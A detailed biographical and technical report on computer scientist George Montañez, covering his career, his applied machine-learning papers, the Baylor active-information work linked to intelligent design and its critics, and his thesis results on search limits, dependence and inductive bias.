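# George Montañez: Career and Research from Baylor and Carnegie Mellon to Harvey Mudd College

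## Education, industry work and the post at Harvey Mudd

George D. Montañez is an associate professor of computer science at Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in Claremont, California. He studies why machine learning works and what limits any method of searching for a solution. In machine learning, a program works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Montañez treats this as a kind of search.

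A search problem, in this sense, is the task of finding an element of a target set, the set of outcomes that count as success, within a larger space of possibilities. Suppose a program has to label ten photographs as cat or dog, which it can do in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. If one mistake is tolerable, the target set contains 11 labelings: the perfect one and the ten with a single error. A blind guess has an 11 in 1,024 chance of success, or about 1.1 percent. A program that reliably does much better must have had help, usually from training examples. Much of Montañez's theory concerns how much help a search needs and where it comes from.

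That question also matters to advocates of intelligent design, the view that some features of nature show empirical evidence of an intelligent cause. Some of them describe evolution as a search that could not succeed without outside help. Biologists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design as an alternative to evolutionary theory. The main promoter of intelligent design is the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle. Montañez has worked with the institute's Walter Bradley Center.

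### Degrees and posts

Montañez earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of California, Riverside. Harvey Mudd College's *Mentors* lists jobs as a web developer at 360 Hubs and a software engineer at Prestige Software, without dates. He earned a master's degree in computer science at Baylor University in Texas in 2011, according to *Green Award*, Baylor's profile of him as an honored alumnus. At Baylor he began working with the engineer Robert Marks, who ran the Evolutionary Informatics Lab.

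He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he earned a second master's degree and a doctorate, both in machine learning. The statistician Cosma Shalizi supervised the doctorate. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship and a Ford Foundation predoctoral fellowship supported him. His thesis, *Why Machine Learning Works* (2017), is dated May 2017. Harvey Mudd College's June 2018 announcement, *Harvey Mudd Welcomes New Faculty* (2018), says he finished "in May", which seems to mean May 2018. But the college had already credited him with the degree in October 2017, in *Montañez Receives IEEE SMC Best Paper Honors* (2017).

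According to Harvey Mudd College, Montañez interned twice at Microsoft Research and once at Yahoo Labs, while Baylor University lists internships at Microsoft Research, Yahoo and Bing. Bing is Microsoft's search engine, so the two accounts agree if one of the Microsoft internships was with the Bing team.

Harvey Mudd hired Montañez in 2017, but he first spent a year at Microsoft, a plan reported in Harvey Mudd College Magazine (2017). He was a data scientist in the company's AI and research division. His appointment as assistant professor took effect on July 1, 2018. Some college pages list him as faculty from 2017, the year he was hired.

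Harvey Mudd's trustees approved Montañez's promotion and tenure in January 2024, effective July 1 (*Harvey Mudd Trustees Approve Spring 2024 Faculty Promotions*, 2024). The announcement does not state his new rank, but Montañez gives his title as associate professor on his home page, as does the college in *Harvey Mudd Professor George Montañez Wins Best Presentation Award for AI Research* (2026), so this report dates that rank from July 2024. Older biographies, such as the one on the site of the technology conference COSM, still list him as an assistant professor. Before the promotion, he held the Iris and Howard Critchell Assistant Professorship, a named chair, for three years. He was also a visiting fellow at Clare Hall, University of Cambridge, during the 2025–26 academic year.

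His main awards, from the two universities' accounts, are these:

| Year | Award | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best paper, CIKM (a conference on information and knowledge management) | "Cross-Device Search," with Ryen White and Xiao Huang |
| 2017 | Best poster and best student paper, International Joint Conference on Neural Networks | "The LICORS Cabinet," on data that vary over space and time, with Cosma Shalizi |
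| 2017 | Best student paper, IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics conference | "The Famine of Forte," from his thesis research |
| 2020 | Best paper, ICAART (a conference on agents and artificial intelligence) | "The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off," with four students |
| 2020 | Claremont Colleges Diversity Mentor Award | Mentoring |
| 2021 | Outstanding Faculty Member, Harvey Mudd | Not specified |
| 2026 | Best oral presentation in its session, machine learning conference in Osaka | "Measuring Task Difficulty via Information Costs," with the alumnus Bill Zhu |

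The "Famine of Forte" paper was selected from more than 1,200 submissions, and Montañez called it "what I consider to be my best work" at the time.

### Predicting the next device

Much of the early applied work has little to do with search in Montañez's theoretical sense. In *Cross-Device Search* (2014), Montañez, White and Huang studied how people move between PCs, smartphones, tablets and game consoles when searching the web. White was at Microsoft Research and Huang at Microsoft. The paper lists Montañez under Carnegie Mellon and does not mention an internship, but the work probably came from one, given the Microsoft co-authors and the proprietary data.

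The data were several months of logs from a large commercial search engine, covering 2.27 billion queries from 33.2 million users in the United States. Sign-in identifiers let the researchers follow the same person from one device to another. Only 5 percent of the users searched on more than one type of device, but they accounted for 16 percent of the queries. Just 420 people used all four types.

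The researchers then defined three prediction tasks using pairs of consecutive queries no more than three hours apart. They described each pair with up to 177 features, such as the hour, the topic of the earlier query and the person's past habits, and trained two standard kinds of classifier on samples of 250,000 pairs. The table shows the accuracy of one, logistic regression. The first column of figures shows the score from always guessing the most common answer.

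| Task | Commonest answer | Previous device only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which device comes next? | 64.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Did the person switch devices? | 49.9% | 58.9% | 77.9% |
| Given a switch, which device comes next? | 45.5% | 78.1% | 93.4% |

Montañez and colleagues acknowledged that the 98.3 percent is less impressive than it looks. People mostly stay on the device they are using, so a model given only the previous device scores 98.3 percent, and the other features add nothing.

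Personal history was most useful in the third task. Adding how often each person used each type of device raised accuracy to about 90 percent, and adding the person's usual moves between devices raised it to about 93 percent. However, the sample for this task included only heavy users, with at least 200 earlier transitions on record.

The switch-detection result needs the most caution. The largest single gain, from 67.4 to 77.8 percent, came from the time elapsed between the two queries, which nobody knows until the second query arrives. The model can therefore use that evidence to fill in a missing device label, but not to forecast a switch. The researchers also trained and tested it on equal numbers of switches and non-switches, whereas the 98.3 percent figure implies that switches make up about 1.7 percent of transitions in ordinary traffic. If the detector's error rate were the same for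 both, only about one in 17 of its alarms on ordinary traffic would be a real switch.

The researchers tried to predict how long a person would wait before the next query, but neither of their models did significantly better than guessing the mean or median delay. They also could not tell from the logs why people changed devices, and outsiders could not rerun the analysis because the data were private.

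### Dividing a time series into states

The second applied project is more closely related to the thesis. A person wearing motion sensors might walk, then row, then climb stairs, and the task is to find where one activity ends and the next begins without any labeled examples. A hidden Markov model is a standard tool for this. In this model, the system is always in one of a few unseen states, and each state produces its own pattern of readings. At every time step, the system either stays in its current state or moves to another with some fixed probability. A training procedure estimates those probabilities from the data.

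Ordinary training often fits the readings best by making the model switch states constantly, which breaks one long walk into hundreds of fragments. *Inertial Hidden Markov Models* (Montanez, Amizadeh and Laptev, 2015) presents two changes to the training that make the model more likely to stay in its current state.

The first method adds a bonus to the count of stays. If the expected counts for a state are 80 stays and 20 departures, ordinary training sets the probability of staying to 80/100, or 0.80. The inertial version adds λ − 1 imaginary stays, where λ controls the strength of the effect. With λ = 101, the estimate becomes (80 + 100)/(100 + 100), or 0.90, and the average visit to that state doubles from five time steps to ten. Training then repeats with the new value. The second method makes the bonus proportional to the expected number of departures, so the states that the model leaves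 most often get the largest correction. Since a fixed bonus would matter less as a series grew, the researchers tied λ to the length of the series. They set the strength of the effect automatically, using a rule based on how unequal the resulting segments were in length.

Montañez describes the tests in full in chapter 9 of his thesis. The real data came from one person wearing five sensor units, which produced 45 signals, during five activities including basketball, rowing and jumping. The team spliced stretches of these recordings into 100 series of 10,000 time steps each. Both inertial models labeled 94 percent of the time steps correctly on average, compared with 79 percent for the ordinary hidden Markov model and 60 percent for the "sticky HDP-HMM," a more elaborate model that other researchers had designed for the same problem. Each inertial model segmented 48 of the 100 series perfectly,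 compared with 9 for the ordinary model and none for the sticky one. The ordinary model found, on average, about 135 times as many segments as there really were.

The gain over the ordinary model is convincing because the two models differ by only one line of the training procedure. The gain over the sticky model is weaker evidence because the team tuned that model's stickiness but left its other settings at their defaults, and Montañez concedes that different settings might have improved it. The sticky model can also infer the number of states, but it could not benefit from this ability here because every method received the true number. A series spliced together from one person's recordings also has cleaner breaks than most real series.

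This work probably came out of the Yahoo internship. Saeed Amizadeh and Nikolay Laptev were both at Yahoo Labs, and the conference poster by Montañez, Amizadeh and Laptev (2015), *Segmenting Multivariate Time Series with Inertial HMMs*, opens with Yahoo's need to monitor millions of time series a day. But the poster lists Montañez under Carnegie Mellon and does not mention an internship, so the link is an inference.

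The thesis uses the model to illustrate the general claim that learning succeeds when what a program observes carries information about what it does not observe. Here, the observations are informative because people rarely change activity from one moment to the next.

### The AMISTAD Lab

At Harvey Mudd, Montañez has worked mostly with undergraduates through the AMISTAD Lab, a research group he directs. The name stands for *Artificial Machine Intelligence = Search Targets Awaiting Discovery*, a phrase devised to fit the letters. *Amistad* is Spanish for friendship, and *La Amistad* was a 19th-century slave ship whose captives revolted and took control. The lab draws a lesson for research from the revolt, that defying consensus is dangerous but sometimes necessary. Montañez similarly objects on his home page to forcing researchers out of academia for questioning majority positions.

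The lab's roster lists 13 current and 70 former students, but it is undated and probably old, so the true total is likely higher. Most come from Harvey Mudd and the neighboring Claremont Colleges, with a few from elsewhere, including Biola University, a Christian university near Los Angeles. The lab also recruits for full-time paid summer research, which the National Science Foundation funds through a program for undergraduates. In the recruiting notice, *AMISTAD Lab* (Harvey Mudd College), the lab promises daily meetings and a high degree of autonomy. It asks for "grit and enthusiasm" and describes coding skill as only good to have.

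By May 2020, less than two years after he started teaching at Harvey Mudd, Montañez had mentored 42 Claremont students on research projects, according to the college's *Montañez Receives Claremont Colleges Diversity Mentor Award* (2020). Five of the six publications in the college's *CS Researchers Present Findings on Machine Learning, Algorithms* (2020) have undergraduate co-authors. One of these, "The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off," won the lab's first best-paper award, at a conference that accepted 16 percent of full papers, as the college noted in *CS Researchers Win Best Paper at ICAART* (2020).

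Lab members have also been recognized in the Computing Research Association's annual undergraduate awards, which cover colleges across North America. Amani Maina-Kilaas won the 2022 award, mainly for a summer spent simulating whether artificial agents gain an advantage from perceiving others' intentions. That summer led to three publications, Maina-Kilaas says in Harvey Mudd College's *Maina-Kilaas '23 Named Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher*. Cynthia Hom, who worked on the same project, received an honorable mention in 2023, which the college announced in *Harvey Mudd Seniors Honored for Computing Research*. Kerria Pang-Naylor, who researched how to infer the most likely cause from limited observations, was one of eight winners for 2025, according to *Harvey Mudd Student Kerria Pang-Naylor Earns Prestigious CRA Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Award*.

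## Active information and the Baylor work with Robert Marks

At Baylor, Montañez worked on a research program that tried to measure, in bits, how much help a search receives. Robert Marks ran the program with William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design and a fellow of the Discovery Institute. They applied the measure mainly to computer simulations of evolution.

### The Evolutionary Informatics Lab

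Marks put the Evolutionary Informatics Lab's website on Baylor's server in June 2007. The lab describes itself as a group of scientists, engineers and mathematicians who study the role of information in evolution. Its members accept that species change over time, but they argue that evolution cannot generate the information it needs to succeed and must get it from outside. They think the evidence strongly supports intelligent design.

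The site lasted about two months. Benjamin Kelley, the dean of engineering, told Marks it had to come down, and Baylor removed it in early August without Marks's permission, according to Marks's lawyer in Woods (2007), *Web site sparks new intelligent design battle at BU*. A Baylor spokesman told Woods that the dispute was only about how people may associate their own work with the university. St. Amant (2007), *New intelligent design conflict hits BU*, reported in the student newspaper that other officials called the work "unapproved research."

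Dembski thought the real reason was intelligent design. In a comment under the newspaper story, he quoted an email in which Kelley cited "several concerned messages" about an interview and a website associated with intelligent design. The email, as quoted, did not mention the use of Baylor's name. If the quotation is accurate, complaints about intelligent design prompted the removal. But Baylor also had grounds to worry about seeming to endorse the work, because the site's launch text, which Dembski (2007) reproduced in *Robert Marks's Evolutionary Informatics Lab*, called the group "Baylor University's Evolutionary Informatics Laboratory."

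The two sides met on August 9, and Marks's lawyer left believing that a disclaimer would settle the matter. Less than two weeks later, according to WORLD's *Not so fast*, Baylor asked Marks to take the lab's name off the top of every page, delete the name of a graduate student who was helping him, and post a 108-word statement denying institutional support. When the lawyer objected that this went beyond what they had agreed, Baylor's general counsel denied that the meeting had produced a final agreement. The film *Expelled* presented Marks as a victim of censorship, but its critics point out in *Robert Marks* that Baylor was willing to host the site on conditions. Marks kept his professorship, but he and Baylor never agreed on terms, so the site moved to an outside server.

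WORLD does not name the graduate student. Montañez's documented work with the group begins with two papers from 2010, three years after the dispute.

### Endogenous, exogenous and active information

The group's central measure compares a search's chance of success with and without help. Let p be the chance that an unassisted guess succeeds, and q the chance that an assisted one does. Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism*, define three quantities:

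- Endogenous information, −log2(p), is the difficulty of the problem without help.
- Exogenous information, −log2(q), is the difficulty that remains with help.
- Active information, log2(q/p), is the difference between the two.

If all ten cat and dog photographs from the earlier example must be labeled correctly, a blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024, so the endogenous information is 10 bits. If someone reveals eight of the labels, only two are left to guess, so q = 1/4 and the exogenous information is 2 bits. The active information is 8 bits, one for each label revealed. Misleading help makes the active information negative. A tip that cut the chance of success to 1/4,096 would supply −2 bits.

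### No Free Lunch and conservation of information

The argument that a search needs such help draws on the No Free Lunch theorems for optimization, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of certain kinds. Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes. A person looking for it will open an average of 2.5 boxes across the four possible hiding places, whatever order they choose. Opening the third box first works well if the prize is there, but adds a step for some of the other hiding places.

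The theorems are about averages, so an algorithm can still do very well on a particular kind of problem. The Evolutionary Informatics Lab accepts this but compares a successful search to a winning lottery ticket. The average ticket loses money, the lab argues, so a winner was either very lucky or had some other advantage. That comparison works only if the problems organisms face are a random sample of all the mathematically possible ones, which the theorems do not show.

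Conservation of information is the group's name for the principle that a search cannot produce this advantage by itself. Dembski and Marks also apply it to the choice of a search. Suppose someone picks a search at random from a collection in which the average chance of success is 1/1,024. At most one in 256 of those searches can have a chance of 1/4 or better, because a larger share would push the average above 1/1,024. Finding such a search blindly therefore takes at least 8 bits of information, which is as much as the search provides. Montañez later extended this result in his thesis. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a blind choice of search and does not show whether anything in nature resembles one.

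### How ev works

The 2010 paper applies these ideas to ev, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Schneider published in 2000. Cells control their genes partly through proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA, known as binding sites. In ev, a protein and its binding sites evolve together.

The program keeps a population of 64 artificial organisms. Each has a genome of 256 bases, the "letters" of DNA, plus five extra at the end. The first half of the genome encodes the protein as 24 numerical weights and a threshold. At the start of a run, ev picks 16 positions in the second half where the protein should bind.

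ev finds where the protein binds by sliding a window of six bases along the genome. At each position it adds up one weight for each base in the window and subtracts the threshold. If the result is positive, the protein binds there. This is a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. The program then counts the places where the protein binds but should not, or should bind but does not. In each generation, the 32 organisms with the fewest mistakes become the parents of the next, and every organism gets one random mutation. A run succeeds when some organism makes no mistakes.

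Schneider presented ev as evidence that genomes gain information by evolving. Montañez and his co-authors replied that ev succeeds because of help built into the program. They listed five sources of active information: the perceptron, the count of mistakes, repeated queries, the selection of good mutations, and a workable mutation rate.

### The perceptron and the Hamming oracle

The most original part of the analysis concerns the perceptron, which applies one threshold to all 256 positions. An extreme threshold therefore makes the protein bind almost everywhere or almost nowhere. When Montañez and colleagues generated ten million random genomes, the protein bound nowhere in about 0.155 percent of them. The chance of getting all tails in 256 coin flips is one in 2^256. The perceptron thus reduces the difficulty of hitting a target with no binding sites from 256 bits to about 9.

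For the actual target, which has 16 sites, the researchers estimated a remaining difficulty of less than 90 bits. On that estimate, the perceptron supplies at least 166 of the 256 bits. The estimate is shaky because it assumes that ev's target is at least as easy to hit as the average arrangement of 16 sites. The researchers' only argument for this assumption is that some runs succeed, which shows that the target is reachable, but it could still be much rarer than average.

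The researchers tested this more directly by changing the target. They used a simulated coin flip to decide whether each position in the second half of the genome was a site, which produced far more sites. The success rate fell from 91 percent to 5 percent at one mutation per organism, and from 99 percent to 0.03 percent at an average of 1.5. At higher mutation rates, no run succeeded within the limit of 100,000 queries.

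This is good evidence that ev's design suits sparse targets, but weaker evidence that the design is unrealistic, because real binding sites are sparse too. By Schneider's figures, *E. coli* has about one site of the kind he studied for every 1,150 positions in its genome.

The group calls the second source, the count of mistakes, a Hamming oracle. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ, and a Hamming oracle answers every guess with its distance from the target. If the target is 1001, for example, the guess 1111 gets the answer 2. Changing the first digit gives 0111, and the answer rises to 3, so the first digit must be 1. Testing each digit this way would reveal ev's whole 256-digit target in 256 guesses.

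Ewert, Montañez, Dembski and Marks had studied such oracles in a conference paper earlier in 2010. They found that evolutionary algorithms beat blind search but use the oracle inefficiently. A method that tracks how often each character occurs in the target can need less than a tenth as many guesses. The lab applied the same analysis to Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, which evolves a line from *Hamlet* out of random letters. In *Weasel Ware*, a guide to its online version, the lab concludes that the active information comes from the oracle, not the evolutionary algorithm.

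That separation is hard to maintain. An oracle's answers have no effect until a procedure uses them, and in ev that procedure is selection. The 2010 paper counts selection as one of the five sources of active information, yet concludes that ev's success "is not due to the evolutionary algorithm."

### The claim of a 700-fold difference

Montañez and colleagues compared ev's algorithm with a simpler one, stochastic hill climbing, to show that evolution uses the available help poorly. Stochastic hill climbing starts with one random genome, then changes one base at a time at random, keeping each change unless it increases the number of mistakes. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times, with up to 100,000 queries (evaluations of a single genome) per run.

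| | Hill climbing | Evolutionary algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 10,000 | 9,115 |
| Average queries for success | 10,601 | 63,568 |
| One divided by that average | 9.4 × 10^-5 | 1.57 × 10^-5 |
| Efficiency given in the paper | 1.09 × 10^-4 | 1.55 × 10^-7 |

The researchers concluded that hill climbing was "roughly 700 times more efficient," the ratio of the two figures in the last row. But the ratio of the query counts, 63,568 to 10,601, is about six.

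The error is almost certainly in the figure for the evolutionary algorithm. Efficiency here is essentially one divided by the number of queries, averaged over all runs, with failures counted as zero. No successful run took more than 100,000 queries, so each contributed at least 10^-5. Since 91 percent of runs succeeded, the average must be at least about 0.9 × 10^-5. The published figure is nearly 60 times smaller than this minimum. Changing it to 1.55 × 10^-5 makes it fit the query counts and reduces hill climbing's advantage to a factor of about seven. Adding the queries used in failed runs to those used in successful ones also gives a factor of about seven.

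The lab says it has published errata for some of its papers, but the copy of this one on Marks's website has the uncorrected figure. After the correction, hill climbing is still ahead, but by far less. Counting queries also favors hill climbing, which matters for biology because a population tests its 64 organisms at the same time. The evolutionary algorithm therefore took an average of 993 generations, while hill climbing took more than 10,000 steps one after another.

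### The journal

The paper appeared in December 2010 in *BIO-Complexity*, a new journal whose stated aim was to test whether intelligent design is a credible explanation for life. Its publisher, the Biologic Institute, started with money from the Discovery Institute. According to *Enter BIO-Complexity*, a critical review by the National Center for Science Education, the editor-in-chief and 24 of the 30 board members had signed a Discovery Institute statement expressing doubt about natural selection. The board included Dembski, a co-author of the ev paper, and Colin Reeves, who edited the paper and was a trustee of a creationist ministry.

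NCSE acknowledges that these ties do not make anyone incompetent to judge a paper, and the board also included two scientists who were not creationists. But acceptance by a journal with this board is little evidence of how the argument would have fared with skeptical reviewers. The journal received the paper on March 25, five weeks before its publisher announced the journal.

### Schneider's reply

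Schneider answered on his website in 2011. His main objection, in *Dissection of "A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism"*, is that Montañez and his co-authors measured the wrong thing. Schneider distinguishes the information needed to locate the binding sites from the information present in them. The first depends on the size of the genome and the number of sites. With 16 sites among 256 positions, it is log2(256/16), or 4 bits per site. The second depends on how much the DNA at the different sites has in common. It starts near zero, because the initial genomes are random, and rises to about 4 bits as the population evolves.

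Schneider also tested what selection contributes by copying the population after 1,000 generations and turning selection off in one copy. The information in the sites decayed in that copy and held steady in the other. He also compared the model with real DNA. He calculated that the genes of *E. coli* need about 10.1 bits per site, and the measured value is about 10.35.

On this view, selection moves information from the environment into the genome, and Schneider built ev to show this. He did not dispute the factor of 700 but called the comparison irrelevant because natural genomes cannot do directed hill climbing. He said evolution has to try changes in many organisms and lose the ones that vary the wrong way, which is inefficient "but it works."

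Some of Schneider's other points are weaker. He objected that the paper treats the target sequences as fixed, when the DNA at ev's binding sites can change. But the paper uses "target" for the positions of the sites, which stay fixed during a run. He also set the threshold to zero and found that the information in the sites still rose to the expected level. This suggests that ev does not depend on the extreme thresholds Montañez and his co-authors emphasized, but Schneider did not report how many runs he did or how long they took.

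Marks replied in September 2011 and conceded the central point, that the genome gains information by extracting it from the environment. Schneider considered the argument over, since he thinks this is what happens in nature. For Marks and Dembski, however, it only shifts the question to how the environment came to hold information that selection could use.

### Where the information comes from

The geneticist Joe Felsenstein had already taken up that question in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb. He was responding to a 2009 paper by Dembski and Marks, but the objection applies equally to the ev paper. In the weasel program, blind guessing needs about 10^40 tries and one version of the program needs about 728, a difference of about 124 bits. Dembski and Marks attribute those bits to the fitness surface, which is how fitness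 varies between neighboring genotypes. The surface is smooth when small genetic changes usually make small differences to fitness.

Felsenstein points out that if real fitness surfaces are smooth, natural selection works. A designer who arranged smooth surfaces would be leaving the rest to evolution, so the argument would support at most a form of theistic evolution, in which God works through natural processes. He also doubts that smoothness needs a designer, because most things in the physical world interact only weakly. Moving a pebble in a backyard, for example, does not rearrange the trees and fences. If weak interactions explain smooth surfaces, the remaining question is where the laws of physics come from, and he thinks few evolutionary biologists will worry about that.

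The Evolutionary Informatics Lab agrees that a problem might be naturally suited to evolutionary search, but it rejects this explanation because it found that people had adapted the program to succeed in every simulation it has examined. But every simulation has a programmer, so this pattern would appear whether or not nature needs one. Both sides now accept that selection can carry information from the environment into a genome. They still disagree about whether the regularities that make this possible need an intelligent cause. Active information cannot settle that because it measures the size of an advantage, not its origin.

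## Dependence, bias and why machine learning works

In his 2017 thesis, Montañez argued that machine learning works because of dependence, which he summarized as "What is seen tells us something about what is unseen." He argued first that any single algorithm does well on only a small share of all possible search problems, and second that when an algorithm does well on an uncertain target, its data must carry information about that target.

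### Classification as a search

Montañez defines an information resource in addition to the search space and the target set. This resource is whatever gives the algorithm information about the target. The algorithm picks an element, gets the resource's information about that element, and uses all the results so far to pick the next one.

In one of his examples, which is like the cat and dog problem but larger, a program must sort 100 new items into two classes, so the space contains 2^100 labelings. The target set contains the labelings that are at least about 90 percent correct, and the information resource is the set of training examples. The program reads all the examples at once and makes a single guess, which is the labeling it outputs.

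He puts the difficulty of this problem at 59 bits, meaning that a random labeling has about a 1 in 2^59 chance of being good enough. That figure matches a limit of nine mistakes, but his formula for the size of the target set allows ten, which would make the difficulty about 56 bits.

Other kinds of learning fit the same description, including predicting numbers, grouping similar items and choosing an algorithm's settings. The choice of data matters in all of them. In another of his examples, zip codes are much more useful than shoe sizes for sorting people into Republicans and Democrats.

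### The Famine of Forte

Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, proved the thesis's main limit on algorithms. Fix an algorithm and a search space Ω. Now consider every problem that pairs a target set T of exactly k elements with an information resource F, where F can be any member of a chosen set of binary strings of at most m digits. Let q(T, F) be the algorithm's expected chance of success per query, and let p = k/|Ω| be the chance that one random guess succeeds. Then, for any m:

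share of problems with q(T, F) ≥ q_min is at most p/q_min

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 elements are targets, so p is 0.00001, and the user wants a success rate of at least 0.1. The limit is 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, so the algorithm can reach that rate on at most 1 problem in 10,000.

The short proof starts with a single information resource. The algorithm's choices over all its queries average out to one probability distribution over the space, and q(T, F) is the probability that this distribution puts on the target set. The probabilities add up to 1 and each element belongs to a fraction k/|Ω| of the possible target sets, so the average of q(T, F) over all target sets is exactly p. In the example, if more than 1 target set in 10,000 reached 0.1, those sets alone would push the average above 0.00001. The same reasoning applies to every information resource, so the result holds for the whole collection.

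This is the averaging argument behind conservation of information. It likewise implies that an algorithm can have b bits of active information on at most a 2^−b share of problems. Montañez also proved that, for a fixed problem, at most a p/q_min share of all possible search strategies reach q_min.

The theorem goes further than the No Free Lunch theorems, which only determine an algorithm's average performance. It also covers problems with very few targets. Earlier results of this kind relied on most possible problems having many targets, which makes random guessing hard to beat.

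However, success per query is a demanding measure. Someone who can make 1,000 guesses may be content with one hit, a rate of 0.001. At that rate, the limit in the example rises to 1 problem in 100. According to Harvey Mudd College, the AMISTAD Lab later extended the results to a wider class of success measures because the original measure did not suit areas such as transfer learning, where a program applies what it learned on one task to another.

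### Rare among possible problems, common in practice

The theorem implies that if an algorithm excels on one class of problems, "that class of problems must be relatively small," Montañez told Harvey Mudd College. He thinks this explains why researchers keep inventing new algorithms and why they have turned to flexible methods such as deep neural networks, which behave like different algorithms under different settings.

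But "relatively small" means small compared with all possible problems. A space of 1,000,000 elements has about 2.8 × 10^53 target sets of size 10. One in 10,000 of those is still about 10^49 target sets for each information resource.

More importantly, a count of possible problems does not show how often each kind occurs. Critics of the No Free Lunch theorems had objected that some problems occur more often than others in the real world. Montañez says his theorem answers them because favorable problems are few "regardless of which distribution holds over them in the real world." That is true of their number, but it does not answer the objection. If favorable problems make up 1 in 10,000 of the possible problems but 99 percent of those that arise, the algorithm will nearly always do well.

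Suppose someone hides a prize in one of 1,000,000 boxes and writes a box number on a note, and an algorithm opens the box named on the note. There are 10^12 possible pairs of prize location and note, and the note is correct in only 10^6 of them. The algorithm therefore succeeds on one problem in a million, exactly the limit the theorem sets for a success rate of 1. But if people write honest notes, the algorithm finds the prize every time, wherever it is.

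The theorem counts every pairing of data with target, so in most of its problems, as with the dishonest notes, the training examples have nothing to do with the right answer. In practice, people choose training examples from the same source as the cases they care about. The thesis accepts the main point, that for an algorithm to gain information on average, "the true distribution over search problems must be biased towards favorable problems."

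The theorem therefore does not limit what a system can learn from informative data. A single learning algorithm can succeed on an enormous variety of tasks if each task's data describe it well, just as one rule for reading notes works for every box. The Famine of Forte is not evidence that a general-purpose AI system must be weak at most real tasks.

Montañez also argues that a close match between an algorithm and a hard problem is evidence against "blind matching by independent mechanisms." This is reasonable, since such a match would be very unlikely by chance. But the dependence can have an ordinary cause. If one camera took both the training and test photos, that common source may be enough to explain the match.

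### How much dependence does success need?

The second half of the argument concerns the problems on which an algorithm does well. Montañez measures dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another on average. He proves that a single guess succeeds with probability

Pr(success) ≤ (I(T;F) + D + 1)/I_Ω

The terms are:

- I(T;F) is the mutual information between the target set and the information resource.
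- D measures how predictable the target set is before the algorithm sees any data. It is zero when every target set of the given size is equally likely. (In full, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual distribution of target sets from the uniform one.)
- The 1 is an upper limit on the contribution of luck.
- I_Ω = −log2(k/|Ω|) is the difficulty of the problem without help, which the Baylor group called endogenous information.

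If there is one target among 2^20 elements, I_Ω is 20 bits. With D = 0 and 9 bits of dependence, the bound is (9 + 0 + 1)/20 = 0.5. With no dependence, the bound is 1/20, or 0.05, but the true chance is about one in a million, so the bound is about 52,000 times too high. This is because the 1 in the numerator adds a full bit for luck, which contributes almost nothing here.

How close the bound comes to the truth depends on the form the information takes. Suppose each of the 2^20 elements has an address of 20 binary digits:

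| Tip | Dependence | Bound | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.05 | 0.00000095 |
| The first 9 digits, always correct | 9 bits | 0.5 | 0.00049 |
| A full address, correct half the time and otherwise random | 9 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two tips differ in information by only a tiny fraction of a bit, but one is about 1,000 times more useful for a single guess. The first nine digits always leave 2,048 candidates.

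The thesis also has an exact formula, and this is what Montañez calls "Why Machine Learning Works in One Equation." The simpler of its two forms is

Pr(success) = (I(T;F) − I_L − H(T) + U₀ + L)/(U₀ − U₁)

Here H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the target, in bits. U₀ and U₁ are the average uncertainties remaining after a miss and after a hit. L is the uncertainty about whether the guess will succeed, and I_L is "leakage," the information that the algorithm had but did not use. For the half-correct address, U₀ is almost exactly 20 and L is 1, so the chance is (9 − 0 − 20 + 20 + 1)/20 = 0.5. For the nine digits, U₀ is only about 11 and L is nearly zero, so the chance falls to 1 in 2,048.

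Leakage matters because dependence alone does not guarantee success. Montañez imagines an algorithm that has the target's exact location on an 8 × 8 grid but nearly always fails because it picks a neighboring square instead.

The exact formula is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it, because calculating L requires already knowing how likely the guess is to succeed. In another grid example, Montañez calculates L using a success rate of 1/8, and the formula returns the same rate, 0.125. He acknowledges that the terms may be hard to know or estimate in practice.

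That example also shows a bigger weakness in the simple bound. The target is a full row or column of the grid, and the algorithm has no information about which one. Only 16 target sets are possible, out of more than 4 billion sets of eight squares, so D is about 28 bits. The bound comes to (0 + 28 + 1)/3, or nearly 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The classification example has the same problem. Montañez assumes that all target sets of the given size are equally likely, which makes D zero. But the good labelings always cluster around the correct one, so very few sets of that size could be the target. With the real value of D, the bound would not rule anything out.

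His conclusion still holds if the proof tracks the correct labeling instead of the whole target set. Suppose all 2^100 labelings are equally likely to be correct. Learning that a guess has at most nine mistakes narrows the possibilities to about 2^41, a gain of 59 bits. The same steps then give essentially the limit he reported, (I + 1)/59, where I is the information the training data contain about the correct labeling.

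### Why a learner needs bias

Even informative data is useless to a learning algorithm that has no inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without this bias can only guess about new cases. Montañez turned this argument into a formal theorem, extended it from two labels to any finite number, and showed that it still holds when some training labels are wrong.

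If the training data give the labels of eight of the ten cat and dog photographs, four labelings fit those data, one for each way of labeling the last two photos. A learner with no bias treats the four as equally good. Whatever the correct labels are, it has a 1/4 chance of getting both right, a 1/2 chance of getting one right and a 1/4 chance of getting neither, the same as flipping a coin for each photo.

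If there are |Y| possible labels, an unbiased learner gets each unseen case wrong with probability 1 − 1/|Y|, however many examples it was trained on. To do better, a learner must be built on the assumption that patterns in the examples will continue in new cases. The theorem covers only cases absent from the training data, since a learner can get the others right by memorizing them.

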